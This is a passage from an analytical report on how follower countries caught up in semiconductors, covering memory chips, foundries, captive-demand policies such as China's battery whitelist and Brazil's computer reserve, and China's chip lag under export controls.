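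Samsung's memory business lost money for its first seven years. According to Kim, it invested three times its semiconductor revenue in 1984 and 1985. It survived because Samsung is a chaebol, a family-controlled conglomerate, and could cover the losses with profits from other businesses. It was also lucky that the United States and Japan signed a trade agreement in 1986 that effectively set a minimum price for DRAM, just when a price war might have driven the Korean newcomers out.

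Accounts of the Korean state's role conflict. Shin describes a private venture that officials doubted. A government think tank argued in a confidential report that a chip industry needed a population of over 100 million and an income per person of over $10,000, which only Japan had in East Asia. But Goldberg and colleagues cite figures showing that the government paid for most of Korea's semiconductor research through the 1980s. Kim thinks the state's main contribution came earlier, when it built up the chaebols with cheap loans for heavy industry. Kim's view seems to reconcile the accounts best, since Samsung itself decided to make chips but could afford to do so partly because of earlier state support.

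### Taiwan takes three decades

Taiwan's economy consisted mostly of small and medium-sized companies, so the state took on the early risk. In the mid-1970s it set up a public pilot plant with the American company RCA. Over the next decade the plant's engineers learned to make increasingly advanced chips, design them, and produce the masks that carry circuit patterns. The government then passed the technology to private industry through licences and new companies, including United Microelectronics and TSMC, which was founded in 1987.

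TSMC worked only as a foundry, so it never had to compete with American companies in design, and its customers avoided the cost of building a factory. About 90% of semiconductor companies now have no factory of their own, and Taiwan makes about 59% of the wafers that chip companies outsource, according to Goldberg and colleagues. In 2018, 31 years after its founding and more than 40 after the pilot plant, TSMC began mass production on its 7-nanometre node. Intel was years late with a comparable process, so TSMC got ahead partly because of Intel's mistakes.

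The three cases compare as follows.

| | Japan (DRAM) | Korea (DRAM) | Taiwan (logic manufacturing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting lag | 1 to 3 years in the mid-1970s | 4 years in 1984 | No comparable measure |
| Years to parity | 8 from the first DRAM, 3 from the start of the VLSI Project | 8 from Samsung's decision to enter | About 31 from TSMC's founding |
| State role | Shared research costs, controlled licences, protected the home market | Cheap credit for conglomerates, later joint research | Ran the pilot plant and set up companies |
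| Source of technology | American licences, then own research | American and Japanese licences, engineers hired in the United States | RCA, then the state laboratory |
| Source of equipment | 70–80% imported in 1976, about half by 1980 | 97% imported in 1989 | Mostly imported |
| Main customers | Japanese electronics companies (22% exported in 1980) | Foreign buyers (90% exported in 1989) | Chip designers, many of them American |

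Taiwan's starting lag is hard to compare with Japan's and Korea's because a foundry sells a manufacturing service, not a series of standard products. Taiwan also took much longer to catch up, perhaps partly because logic chips are difficult to make, but one case is not enough to tell.

### Why memory changed leaders twice and then stopped

In Shin's account, DRAM chips were interchangeable, so buyers could easily switch to a newcomer's. Memory also takes less design work than other advanced chips, and success depended mainly on building large factories and running them well. Every company had to replace its equipment for each new generation, which gave followers a regular chance to enter with the latest machines. Leaders tended to be cautious about adopting new wafer sizes, while followers had more reason to take the risk.

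By the early 1990s many Japanese companies regarded DRAM as a low-margin business and were investing in more specialised chips, which gave Samsung an opening. Chuma and Hashimoto put more weight on coordination, arguing that Japanese companies remained excellent at research but could not coordinate design, manufacturing and sales well enough as all three became more complicated. By 1997 the American company Micron, which published little research, had shrunk its 16M chip to a fifth of the size of NEC's 1991 version. Both explanations fit the evidence and imply that a technical lead is not enough to keep first place.

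Yet Samsung did keep first place, and Shin gives four reasons.

- **Investment:** From 1993 to 2000 it spent 4.7 times as much a year on DRAM as the average of the four main Japanese producers, and it moved early again when the industry switched to 12-inch wafers.
- **Speed of production:** Engineers from design and manufacturing worked together at one site. In 2001 the first full run on Samsung's 12-inch line had a yield of almost 80%, which the industry had thought impossible. Samsung also used techniques from future generations to shrink its current chips.
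- **Flash memory:** This type of memory, which keeps its contents without power, became a huge market through mobile devices. Samsung could make it on ageing DRAM lines and so got more use from each factory. A follower that made only DRAM could not.
- **Technical standards:** In the early 1990s a DRAM chip had to meet about 10 standards. By the end of the decade one new type had about 330. The leader helped to write them and knew earlier what to build.

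Price wars also became more dangerous for weaker companies. *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle* (Lee, 2015) describes how DRAM makers raced to add capacity before the 2008 crash and were reluctant to cut output even as prices plunged.

Microprocessors, the general-purpose chips that run computers, had no such change of leader. Intel made the first in 1971 and still led the market when Shin was writing, with AMD, also American, in second place. Shin attributes this to microprocessors being harder to design than memory. He describes both as extremely capital-intensive, so factory costs cannot explain much of the difference. Software is probably part of the reason too, because programs compiled for one type of microprocessor generally do not run on another. TSMC now makes the best processors, but American companies still design most of them.

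Followers have taken the lead before in DRAM, the memory used in an AI chip's HBM, though not since the 1990s. They have not done so in microprocessor design, which is the closer comparison for the chip's logic die.

### Foreign technology in every case

Goldberg and colleagues reviewed the history of government support for chips and found that no country outside the United States had developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. In Japan, the trade ministry decided which companies could buy foreign licences, and in 40% of cases it made the parties change the terms in Japan's favour. This gave Japanese companies, then little known abroad, more bargaining power than they would have had alone.

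Korean companies drew on even more foreign sources. Samsung bought its 64K and 256K designs from Micron, one of several small American DRAM makers then short of money and under pressure from Japan. Kenney cites a count of 53 technology agreements, most of them with American companies. Samsung and its rivals also opened laboratories in Silicon Valley and recruited engineers there. They sometimes used patented technology without permission and paid when they lost in court. Royalties to American companies came to more than 10% of the value of Korean chip production, and royalties to Japanese companies came to another 2%.

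Much of the remaining know-how came from equipment suppliers, who sent engineers to install their machines and teach Korean staff to use them. Korea still imported 97% of its chipmaking equipment in 1989, and Kim gives a figure of 91% for 1994. A researcher at Hyundai, another chaebol, saw this reliance on imports as an advantage, because Korean companies could choose the best American or Japanese machine for each step, while Japanese chipmakers tended to stay with their usual domestic suppliers.

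Korea's 1M chip was the one partial test of what happens when foreign companies stop sharing. No foreign company would supply a design for it, so the Korean government organised the joint project that Kenney describes, which succeeded two years after Japan did. By then Korean companies had produced two generations of DRAM, and they could still buy any machine they wanted. The episode suggests that a follower with some experience can cope with losing access to designs, but it provides little evidence about losing access to equipment.

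Goldberg and colleagues found a pattern in only a few cases, and countries that could buy foreign technology had little reason to do without it, so the finding does not prove that a country needs such technology to catch up. All three successful followers were also American allies during the Cold War, which Goldberg and colleagues offer as one reason why China, with similar policies, has made less progress. The pattern does mean that none of the catch-up times in the table applies directly to a follower under export controls. Such a follower would probably take longer, but history does not show how much longer.

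### The followers that failed

Japan, Korea and Taiwan are well known because they succeeded, and a forecast based only on successes will be too optimistic. If three of ten countries caught up in ten years and the other seven never did, a forecast based on those three would be ten years, even though most of the countries failed. Shin counts only two changes of national leadership in more than five decades of the chip industry, both in memory chips, and calls success "more an exception than a rule".

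European companies kept up fairly well with American ones in the 1950s and early 1960s. Langlois and Steinmueller say they did this by adopting American advances, usually under licence from large electronics companies like themselves and almost never from the specialised chipmakers. Japanese companies bought licences from the specialists as well. When the industry moved to silicon transistors and then to integrated circuits, Europe's electronics companies came to depend on foreign suppliers.

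Korean chipmakers also had some expensive failures. Hyundai entered the industry in 1983, the same year as Samsung, but chose a different type of memory that was harder to make. Kenney reports that it lost $345 million on its first attempt, a factory in Silicon Valley. It then bought a design for 256K DRAM but could not get the yield above 30%. It eventually learned the process by making chips for Texas Instruments under contract, and first made a profit in 1988. Goldstar, now LG, began with logic chips, lost a major American order because of poor quality and turned to DRAM only in 1989. All three companies had rich parent companies and access to foreign technology, but only Samsung led the world market by 1992.

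Japan later tried to regain the lead and failed. NEC and Hitachi merged their DRAM businesses at the end of the 1990s to form Elpida, which later took over Mitsubishi's. Elpida started with decades of experience, strong research and domestic equipment suppliers, but Japan's share of the DRAM market had fallen to around 10% by 2008, and Micron bought Elpida in 2013.

Korea tried to move beyond memory. In 1993 memory made up about 85% of its chip production but only 28% of world chip demand, and Samsung's chairman said publicly that relying on DRAM was too risky. Samsung later became the leader in flash memory too, but American companies kept their lead in microprocessors.

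## When does a reserved home market speed catch-up?

Japanese chipmakers sold mostly at home while they were catching up, and Korean ones sold mostly abroad, so a follower can evidently succeed either way. A government that wants to build up a domestic industry can use rules or pressure to reserve purchases for domestic suppliers, even when foreign products are better or cheaper. These reserved purchases are called captive demand. China used captive demand for electric vehicle batteries and now uses it for AI chips. Brazil tried it with computers and never caught up.

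### How captive demand could work

When a government makes its companies buy a domestic chip that costs more than the foreign one, the producer can count on sales it would otherwise have lost, so it can risk building a larger factory. As its cumulative output rises, its costs fall along the learning curve. It also earns money for research on the next generation. This revenue may matter more than the experience, because Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of memory chips did little to cut the cost of the next. Customers also find faults that the producer's own tests miss, and they adapt their software and products to the chip.

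The size of the reserved market limits how far this can go. Suppose that the follower sells only at home, the leader sells everywhere else, and neither learns from the other. If the home market is a constant share h of world demand, the leader's cumulative output drifts towards (1 − h) / h times the follower's, whatever the ratio was at the start. With a learning rate of 20%, the follower's cost relative to the leader's drifts towards

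cost ratio = ((1 − h) / h)^0.32

A follower whose home market is half of world demand eventually matches the leader's costs. With a fifth of world demand, the follower's costs stay about 1.6 times the leader's, and with a twentieth, about 2.6 times. A follower with a small home market therefore needs exports or spillovers to match the leader's costs.

### How it can fail

A producer with guaranteed buyers loses little by selling a bad product. Learning takes deliberate work by engineers, and a company that can pass its costs on to captive customers has less reason to pay for that work.

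Protection can also attract too many producers. If eight equal companies share the market, each has an eighth of the experience a single company would have, or three fewer doublings. At a learning rate of 20%, their costs are almost twice as high, unless they learn from each other. But a single protected company would have no domestic rival to push it, so a government has to trade scale against competition.

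The third danger is harm to buyers. Batteries and chips are inputs, so a rule that makes them worse or more expensive harms the companies that use them. If those companies then sell less, they also buy fewer of the protected inputs.

### China's battery whitelist

China subsidised EV purchases from 2010 to 2022. Between January 2016 and June 2019, a car qualified only if its battery came from a whitelist of approved producers, all of them Chinese. The share of EV models in China with Chinese batteries rose from below 70% in 2016 to nearly 90% in 2019. Outside China, the share rose from almost zero in 2016 to 4% in 2019 and 11% in 2020.

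Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, estimated how much production experience contributed. They had data on EV models in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020, covering about 95% of world sales, and knew who supplied each model's battery. Battery prices are commercial secrets, so they worked backwards from the price of the car:

car price = battery cost + other costs + battery maker's margin + carmaker's margin

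They inferred the carmaker's margin from how strongly buyers respond to price. On average, a 1% price rise cut a model's sales by about 3.5%, which limits how far a carmaker can price above its costs. They estimated the battery maker's margin using a model of bargaining between carmakers and battery makers. They then separated the battery's cost from the cost of the rest of the car by comparing cars that differed in battery size, supplier, horsepower and other features.

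Experience can lower a battery maker's costs, but low costs can also add to its experience by increasing sales. To isolate the effect of experience, Barwick and colleagues used differences in sales that came from government policy. A battery maker gained experience faster if its customers sold cars in countries with generous subsidies, or if it was on China's whitelist, whether or not it was good at making batteries.

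In the revised version of their paper, Barwick and colleagues estimate that a supplier's costs fell by 9.2% each time its cumulative output doubled. Their estimate in the first version was 7.5%, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 14%. SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, summarises the revised paper in *It's Not Just Subsidies*, which attributes 42% of the fall in battery costs to experience and 34% to technical progress across the industry. In the first version these shares were about 36% and 40%, so it is unclear whether experience or technical progress contributed more.

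Chinese battery producers started well behind their Korean and Japanese rivals. According to the first version, the part of battery cost that depends on experience was about $750 per kilowatt-hour in 2014 for BYD and CATL, the two leading Chinese companies, compared with $650 for the Korean companies and $550 for the Japanese. At a learning rate of 7.5%, the gap with Japan corresponds to a roughly 16-fold difference in experience. BYD and CATL caught up with the Korean companies by 2018 and the Japanese by 2020.

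The whitelist alone explains only a small part of this. In Barwick and colleagues' simulations, it raised Chinese battery makers' sales by 24% between 2016 and 2020, and 24% more experience would cut costs by only about 3% at the revised learning rate. The effect was probably larger for BYD and CATL, which gained most of the sales. Most of the extra demand came from China's purchase subsidies, which raised EV sales in the country by about 2.7 million. The whitelist reduced EV sales by about 61,000 but directed more of the demand to Chinese producers.

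By the first version's estimates, China still gained $3.65 billion from the whitelist, counting company profits and benefits to car buyers, minus subsidy spending. Without learning, the gain would have been only $0.67 billion. Barwick and colleagues also simulated introducing the same rule five years later.

| Effect on China (billions of dollars, rounded) | Whitelist in 2016–19 | Whitelist in 2021–24 |
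|---|---|---|
| Battery makers' profits | +3.17 | +0.29 |
| Carmakers' profits | +0.19 | −1.40 |
| Benefits to car buyers | −0.80 | −3.39 |
| Savings on subsidies | +1.08 | +2.85 |
| Total | +3.65 | −1.65 |

The delay turns the gain into a loss because the foreign companies would have had a much larger lead in experience by 2021. Battery prices had also fallen below $200 per kilowatt-hour, so there was less left to save. The simulation assumes that subsidy rates and market structure stayed as they were in 2020, but the revised paper also concludes that a five-year delay would have harmed China. Battery makers would still have profited, so a government that wants domestic suppliers for strategic reasons might accept the loss.

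Other countries lost $7.64 billion from the actual whitelist, according to SCCEI. The first version of the estimate was $5.88 billion, about two-thirds of which fell on Japan and South Korea. Their battery makers lost sales and learned more slowly, which raised costs for the American and European carmakers they supplied.

China's carmakers earned less in 2016 and 2017, when some had to switch to more expensive domestic batteries, and more from 2018 to 2020. The policy's design probably helped to shorten the period of lower earnings. Subsidies depended on a car's driving range and shrank over time, so producers had to improve. Sales were also concentrated in two companies, which matters if battery makers learn little from each other. Barwick and colleagues estimated, though imprecisely, that a company learned only about 4% as much from a domestic rival's output as from its own.

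### Japan's protected market for memory chips

Baldwin and Krugman (1986), in *Market Access and International Competition*, asked whether Japan could have exported 16K memory chips without a protected home market. American companies supplied 88% of these chips in the United States and 72% in third countries, but only about 13% in Japan. Shipping was cheap, and the large Japanese electronics companies that made chips also bought them, so American producers accused these companies of colluding to keep foreigners out. In Baldwin and Krugman's model, a 26% tariff would have held American sales in Japan to the same level.

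Baldwin and Krugman's model has six identical American companies and three identical Japanese ones. Each chooses its factory capacity at the start, and its yield then rises as it processes more batches. They took the strength of learning, equivalent to a learning rate of about 18%, from an earlier study and fitted the rest of the model to prices and sales from 1978 to 1983.

At equal output, the Japanese companies' costs would have been about 6% higher than the American companies'. But only three Japanese companies shared the protected market, so each made about 29.5 million chips, compared with 25.5 million for each American company. The extra volume brought the cost of making one more chip slightly below the American level. The Japanese companies then sold almost a third of their output abroad.

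In Baldwin and Krugman's model, protection created a Japanese export industry but left Japan worse off overall. When they removed the tariff, no Japanese company entered the market, because a company that lost sales at home had higher costs, which lost it more sales until it could not make a profit. A seventh American company entered instead, the price in Japan fell from $1.47 to $1.37, and Japan was about 6% better off by their measure of economic welfare.

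Baldwin and Krugman called this a preliminary attempt, and their result that no Japanese company would enter is probably too strong. Learning was so steep that a standard model of competition had room for only two companies, so they had to assume much weaker competition than usual. They also assumed that companies learned nothing from their rivals, but Irwin and Klenow later found large spillovers. Finally, they treated all chips as identical, but Hewlett-Packard found in 1980 tests that Japanese 16K chips had fewer errors, so some Japanese buyers may have preferred Japanese chips for their quality.

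The calculation also covers only one generation of chips, so it leaves out any help that making 16K chips gave Japanese companies with 64K chips, the generation in which they took the lead.

Korea exported about 90% of its chips in 1989, which shows that a follower in memory chips did not need a reserved home market. Exporting also put pressure on Samsung to improve, because foreign customers had no reason to accept poor chips. A company that lacked Samsung's rich parent group or its access to foreign buyers would find it harder to catch up without a reserved home market.

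### The American military as first customer

The United States government helped create the market for integrated circuits, which combine many components on one chip. In the early 1960s most private buyers doubted that the chips were worth using, and IBM decided against them for its 360 series of computers. Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, credits two government decisions with moving integrated circuits into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA chose them for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose them for its Minuteman II missile.

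The website History of Computer Communications gives the government's purchases year by year.

| Year | Total sales | Government purchases | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

The government's share fell even though its spending kept growing, because private purchases grew faster, from nothing in 1962 to $22 million in 1965 and $197 million in 1968. Many circuits had cost more than $100 when the government was the only customer, but by November 1965 industrial buyers could buy some simple ones for a dollar, according to Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965).

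The first orders were small compared with their effects. Computer History Museum's *1962* puts Apollo's purchases at 200,000 chips for $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million in total. Noyce, who ran the semiconductor division of Fairchild, one of the main suppliers, estimated in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that an initial $2 million of government money led to about $100 million of research spending, much of it by companies. Fairchild and Texas Instruments had half the market in 1964, but more than twenty other companies competed for the rest.

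The US military's purchases of electronics are only weak evidence that captive demand helps a follower, because American companies had no foreign leader to catch. The military also wanted small, reliable electronics and was willing to pay more for them, so it did not have to accept a worse product to support a domestic supplier.

Military demand later became less useful to the industry. Slomovic reports that the government's share of American semiconductor sales fell from 48% in 1960 to 12% in 1977. The military wanted chips that could withstand radiation and extreme temperatures and that suppliers would keep making for decades. Commercial companies became less willing to make such chips, and the military found it harder to stay at the technological frontier. A reserved market whose requirements are too unusual can therefore pull producers away from what other customers want.

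### Brazil's reserved computer market

In 1977 Brazil's military government began to reserve the small-computer market for domestic companies. Foreign companies such as IBM could still make mainframes in Brazil, but not microcomputers. Domestic producers copied American designs, including Apple's and later IBM's, and sold the copies almost entirely in Brazil.

Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, collected newspaper price lists for 513 Brazilian computer models from 1984 to 1992. They estimated how much features such as memory, disk space and a faster processor added to the price, so they could compare equivalent machines across years and with American ones. A computer cost 70% to 100% more in Brazil than on the international market. For a given price, Brazilian buyers in 1985 got what American buyers had got in mid-1981, and by 1990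 the lag had grown to more than five years.

Brazil's industry improved. The dollar price of equivalent machines fell by about 4.6% a quarter, or 17% a year, from 1984 to 1990. But foreign producers were improving at least as fast, so the lag did not close.

One reason was that local-content rules forced computer makers to use domestic transistors, capacitors and picture tubes, which cost two to five times the international price. The market was also small and divided. Ten companies made about 80% of legal sales, which was about 15,000 microcomputers each on average in 1986, when the country produced 183,000.

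Many buyers avoided the rules. Large companies and public bodies were easy to inspect, but individuals could buy smuggled machines, which by one estimate made up 65% of the market by 1991. Luzio and Greenstein first estimated that protection cost buyers of legal machines the equivalent of a third of their spending, then lowered the estimate to nearly 20% in the version they published in 1995.

Fernando Collor became president in 1990 after promising to end the policy, and the threat of imports quickly led companies to cut prices and drop inefficient models. Dollar prices for equivalent machines began to fall by 15% a quarter. Changes in the exchange rate exaggerate the shift, but the quarterly fall in inflation-adjusted local prices also sped up, from 6.6% to 9.4%. Producers could apparently have cut prices earlier.

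Beck judges the policy more favourably in *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990*, crediting it with building local technical ability and limiting foreign companies' influence for more than a decade. Much of that ability went to waste when the market opened. Many engineers lost their jobs, and those who stayed eventually became sales representatives for joint ventures with foreign companies.

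### Conditions for success

These cases suggest five conditions under which captive demand should help a follower. The cases are too few to prove any of them, but a forecaster can check each against data.

- The home market is a large share of world demand. China became the largest EV market in 2015. By Baldwin and Krugman's figures, Japan accounted for about 29% of demand for 16K chips, which was enough for three companies to match the Americans' scale. A follower with a much smaller share should stall at higher costs unless it can export.
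- The leader's head start is still small compared with what the reserved market can buy. A simple test is to divide the difference in cumulative output by the follower's expected yearly sales. If the answer is many years and the leader is still growing, protection has probably come too late.
- A few producers compete for the market, and each can approach the leader's output. Total domestic production is a poor guide if it is spread over many companies.
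- Producers can get the machines and parts they need at close to world prices and quality. Brazil's computer makers could not, and a larger reserved market would have increased their demand for bad inputs without making the inputs any better.
- Producers expect protection to shrink, or have to meet rising standards to keep it. China's battery makers faced both kinds of pressure. Brazil's computer makers faced little until 1990.

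If the conditions hold, buyers who are free to choose should start buying the follower's product within a few years. The share of EV models sold outside China that used Chinese batteries rose from almost zero to 11% in four years, while Brazil's computer makers still had no significant exports after more than a decade of protection.

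## Why did China catch up in ships and solar panels but not in advanced chips?

China went from a minor producer to the world's largest in several industries, including batteries. This took about nine years in shipbuilding, four in solar panels and 17 in displays. Chinese governments have tried to build a chip industry since the 1960s, but China's best chipmakers are still years behind the leaders.

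Four differences between these industries probably explain much of the contrast: how fast the leaders improve, whether a newcomer can buy the production equipment, how much production depends on tacit knowledge (what people learn by doing the work and cannot easily write down), and how well an inferior product sells if it is cheap enough.

### Ships

Around 2000 China built less than 10% of the world's ships. In 2002 its premier hoped it would be the largest producer by 2015. The government made shipbuilding a strategic industry in its five-year plan for 2006 to 2010, and China overtook Japan and South Korea in 2009.

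Trade agreements prohibit many kinds of subsidy, so governments rarely publish what they spend on them. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) infers China's shipbuilding subsidies from the behaviour of its shipyards. If a yard suddenly builds more ships than its size and the prices of steel and ships can explain, its costs have probably fallen, and the paper's model treats the unexplained part of that fall as a subsidy. The paper estimates that subsidies totalled $91 billion from 2006 to 2013. More than two-thirds of that made new shipyards cheaper to open, for example through low-priced coastal land.

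They estimate that the policy raised China's share of the world market by more than 40%, and that 70% of the expansion took business from Japan and South Korea. It was a bad investment financially, because each dollar of subsidy added only 18 cents to the lifetime profits of Chinese shipbuilders. Subsidies for new yards did the most harm because they attracted small, inefficient companies. More than 30 yards a year opened in China during the boom, compared with one or two each in Japan and South Korea, and many had no work after ship prices collapsed in 2008. Subsidies for production and investment did better, adding about $1.53 to the industry's revenue for each dollar spent.

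New Chinese yards had an easy product to sell, because ships of the same type and size are much alike. Barwick and colleagues found that type, size and date explain 93% of the variation in price among dry bulk carriers and 94% among tankers. Knowing which yard built the ship explains little more. They also found no evidence that yards' costs fall as the whole industry gains experience.

### Solar panels

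China made 1.6% of the world's solar cells and modules in 2003. By 2007 it was the largest producer, with a share of 27% or 35% depending on the source. *Innovation and international technology transfer* (de la Tour, Glachant and Ménière, 2010) uses patents and interviews with ten Chinese companies to examine how this happened so quickly.

Manufacturers make solar panels in four steps: they purify silicon, cast it into ingots and slice these into wafers, turn the wafers into cells, and join the cells into modules. For the last two steps, a newcomer could buy a complete, ready-to-run production line. In 2009, 15 companies sold such lines for cells and 26 sold them for modules, and equipment purchases usually included staff training. People brought much of the remaining know-how with them. In the three largest Chinese solar companies, 61% of board members had studied or worked abroad.

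China did much worse at purifying silicon, which requires precise control of chemical reactions, than at the later steps of making solar panels. It made only 2.5% of the world's silicon in 2007. Equipment suppliers were scarce in the early steps, and the know-how was harder to acquire. The comparison is useful because the country, the years and the final product are the same. China later became the largest producer of silicon too, so these obstacles only delayed it.

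City governments subsidised the solar industry heavily. In *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025) identified 78 city subsidy policies and compared the cities that adopted them with similar cities that never did. Solar patenting rose by 64% in the subsidised cities. Using a model of the whole economy, they estimate that the subsidies explain about half of the fall in solar prices and brought Chinese citizens $1.65 of benefit per dollar spent, excluding environmental gains. The $1.65 includes benefits to electricity users, so it is not comparable with the 18 cents for ships.

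But the first of these policies dates from 2007, when China was already in first place, so they cannot explain how it got there. A reserved home market cannot explain it either, because China exported about 98% of its production in 2008 and accounted for only about 2% of world demand in 2009. The central government created a large home market only after the financial crisis, when European governments cut their solar subsidies, according to IGCC's *How solar developed from the bottom up in China*.

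### Displays

Displays are the closest of these products to chips. Manufacturers build millions of transistors on a sheet of glass in a cleanroom, and a new factory can cost $7 billion and take three to four years to build. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in the Display Industry?* (2024) reports that China's share of the world's liquid crystal displays (LCDs) rose from almost nothing in 2004 to 72% in 2024, while South Korea's fell from 36% to 4%. Most of the change came late in that period. At the end of 2010, China still imported the vast majority of its larger television panels, according to DIGITIMES. China passed South Korea in total display sales in 2021, according to market research figures cited by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

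The Chinese state provided up to 75% of the capital for LCD factories, according to Display Daily. ITIF, a Washington think tank critical of Chinese industrial policy, estimates that the largest producer, BOE, received $3.9 billion in subsidies from 2010 to 2021. It also attributes part of the industry's rise to stolen technology. Korean companies moved on to OLED screens, a newer type common in phones, but China followed. Its share of OLED production grew from about 1% in 2014 to just over half in early 2024. ITIF thinks Chinese displays are now at most about 18 months behind Korean ones.

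BOE has no trouble buying machines. For one new OLED factory it expected to spend about 18% more on equipment than Samsung did for a competing one.

### The four differences compared

| | Ships | Solar cells and modules | Displays | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast the leaders improve | Slowly | Prices fell about 15% a year from 2004 to 2019 | LCDs spread in the 1990s, OLEDs in the 2010s | AI chips get about 1.6 times faster each year |
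| Can a newcomer buy the equipment? | Yes | Yes, as complete production lines | Yes | Not the most advanced machines, if it is Chinese |
| Tacit knowledge | Moderate | Low | High | Very high |
| Can an inferior product sell? | Yes | Yes | Yes, in cheaper devices | Yes for older uses, poorly at the frontier |
| China's years to first place | 9 (2000–2009) | 4 (2003–2007) | 17 (2004–2021) | Not there yet |

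The entries without numbers are rough judgements, and four industries are too few to show which difference matters most. Displays are the most informative case because ITIF considers a modern display factory at least as complex and expensive as one for 7- to 10-nanometre chips. High costs and difficult processes therefore seem to slow China but not stop it, as long as it can buy the machines and find customers for its early products.

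Equipment cannot be the whole explanation, though, because China was already well behind in chips when controls on machines were much looser.

### Chinese chip policy since the 1960s

After Mao's death in 1976, China's leaders financed the chip industry generously. From the 1980s they also sought joint ventures with foreign chip companies to get the kind of foreign technology that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had relied on.

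Minnich, a political scientist whose work Goldberg and colleagues summarise, argues that China lacked the bargaining power to get chip technology until the 2010s. A government can require foreign companies to share their technology in exchange for permission to sell in its country. This works if the companies badly want the country's customers. But much of China's demand for chips came from factories that put them into products for export, and Chinese consumers bought relatively little. Keeping foreign chips out would presumably have hurt those factories more than it hurt the chip companies. China repeatedly failed to attract the partners it wanted. After it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it also left formal technology-sharing requirements out of its chip policy, although it made such demands extensively for cars and wind turbines.

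China had almost no home market for solar panels, but Chinese buyers did not need bargaining power to get the equipment to make them, because dozens of companies were competing to sell it. Bargaining power matters more when a few companies control the technology and can refuse to share it, as in chips, so the solar case need not contradict Minnich.

In 2014 the Chinese government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, to invest in chip companies. It raised a second round in 2019 and a third in 2024. *Korea's memory fortress under pressure as China advances* (Jo, 2026) puts the total at about $95 billion and reports that the third round covers the whole supply chain, including equipment, AI chips and HBM. China's bargaining position had also improved by then, because its consumers had become richer and foreign companies wanted to sell to them.

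The total is close to the $91 billion estimated for shipbuilding. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the fund buys shares that may keep their value, and local governments support chipmakers separately. Still, a lack of money does not seem to be the main reason China is behind in advanced chips.

Other governments also spend heavily on chips. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that China's support is not out of line with other countries' once they allow for the size of its market. They counted policies from 2010 to 2022 in a trade database and used foundry prices to estimate subsidies from 2004 to 2019. The policy count probably understates China's support because, apart from the Big Fund, the database leaves out the government's financial aid, much of which comes from local authorities. The subsidy estimates stop in 2019. China could therefore have become an outlier since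 then, and neither method would show it.

### How far behind are SMIC and CXMT?

In logic chips, the simplest way to measure China's lag is to compare when TSMC and SMIC began producing at each node.

| Node | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | About 4 years |
| 16/14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | About 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2022 (simple chips), 2023 (phones) | 4 to 5 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 | Not by late 2025 | More than 5 years |

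SMIC's lag behind TSMC hardly changed between 28 and 7 nanometres, because the two companies advanced at about the same speed. To close a four-year lag in eight years, SMIC would have had to advance 1.5 times as fast as TSMC. Instead it stalled after 7 nanometres, and McGuire wrote in *China's AI Chip Deficit* in December 2025 that it still could not produce at a more advanced node. The last Nvidia AI chip at 7 nanometres was the A100, from 2020. McGuire wants to keep export controls and so has a reason to stress that they work, but SMIC's low transistor density also supports his claim.

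SMIC reached 7 nanometres without EUV by using deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, an older technique that uses light of a longer wavelength. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. They can print features for a 28-nanometre chip in one exposure. For much finer features, the chipmaker has to split a layer's pattern into parts and print them one after another, which is called multipatterning. This takes longer and adds chances for error. If each of four exposures comes out right 95% of the time, all four come out right only 81% of the time.

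China's main producer of DRAM memory chips, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), has been able to sell an inferior product, but mostly at a loss. It is about ten years old, has around 4% of the world market and made its first profit in 2025. Korea's National Academy of Engineering reported in late 2025 that Chinese companies were mostly at the 1z node, two to three generations behind the leaders, which were at 1b and 1c.

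According to Jo, Korean experts generally put China's lag in memory at two to three years, far shorter than it was a decade ago. Shim Dae-yong, who spent 26 years working on memory at the Korean company SK hynix, thinks it is more than five years and may be growing. TrendForce's *HBM Expert Says Korea–China Memory Gap Exceeds 5 Years* (2026) reports his argument that, although the American company Micron made 1a chips with multipatterning, EUV is practically indispensable from 1b onwards. CXMT may therefore have only one more node before it gets stuck as SMIC did. The lower estimate is probably a fair measure of how old CXMT's technology is, but Shim's is safer for forecasting because it accounts for CXMT's lack of EUV machines.

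Flash memory supports the idea that lithography is the main obstacle. Manufacturers increase its capacity mostly by stacking more layers of cells, which does not require EUV. Chinese flash chips have 232 layers, compared with 286 to 321 for the Korean leaders' chips. The academy even considers a wafer-bonding technique from China's Yangtze Memory Technologies more advanced than the Korean equivalent.

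### What the export controls removed

SMIC had ordered an EUV machine from ASML, but in 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not renew the export licence. No Chinese chipmaker has received one since. This removed the normal route to nodes beyond 7 nanometres and, as it turned out, to the newest DRAM, though it did not affect the chips SMIC was making at the time.

In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of AI chips at least as good as the A100. The same rules stopped American companies from supplying equipment to Chinese factories that make advanced logic and memory chips, and American engineers from working there without a licence. Chinese designers also lost the right to have advanced AI chips made abroad, although McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. The equipment controls matter beyond lithography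 because factories also need machines to etch, deposit and inspect each layer.

The Dutch government added restrictions in 2023 and 2025, according to Griessel's *China Has Made Its Biggest Breakthrough Yet In Homegrown Chip Manufacturing* (2026). The 2023 rules covered ASML's better immersion machines. Chinese chipmakers can still buy many older ones, and China accounted for roughly 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026.

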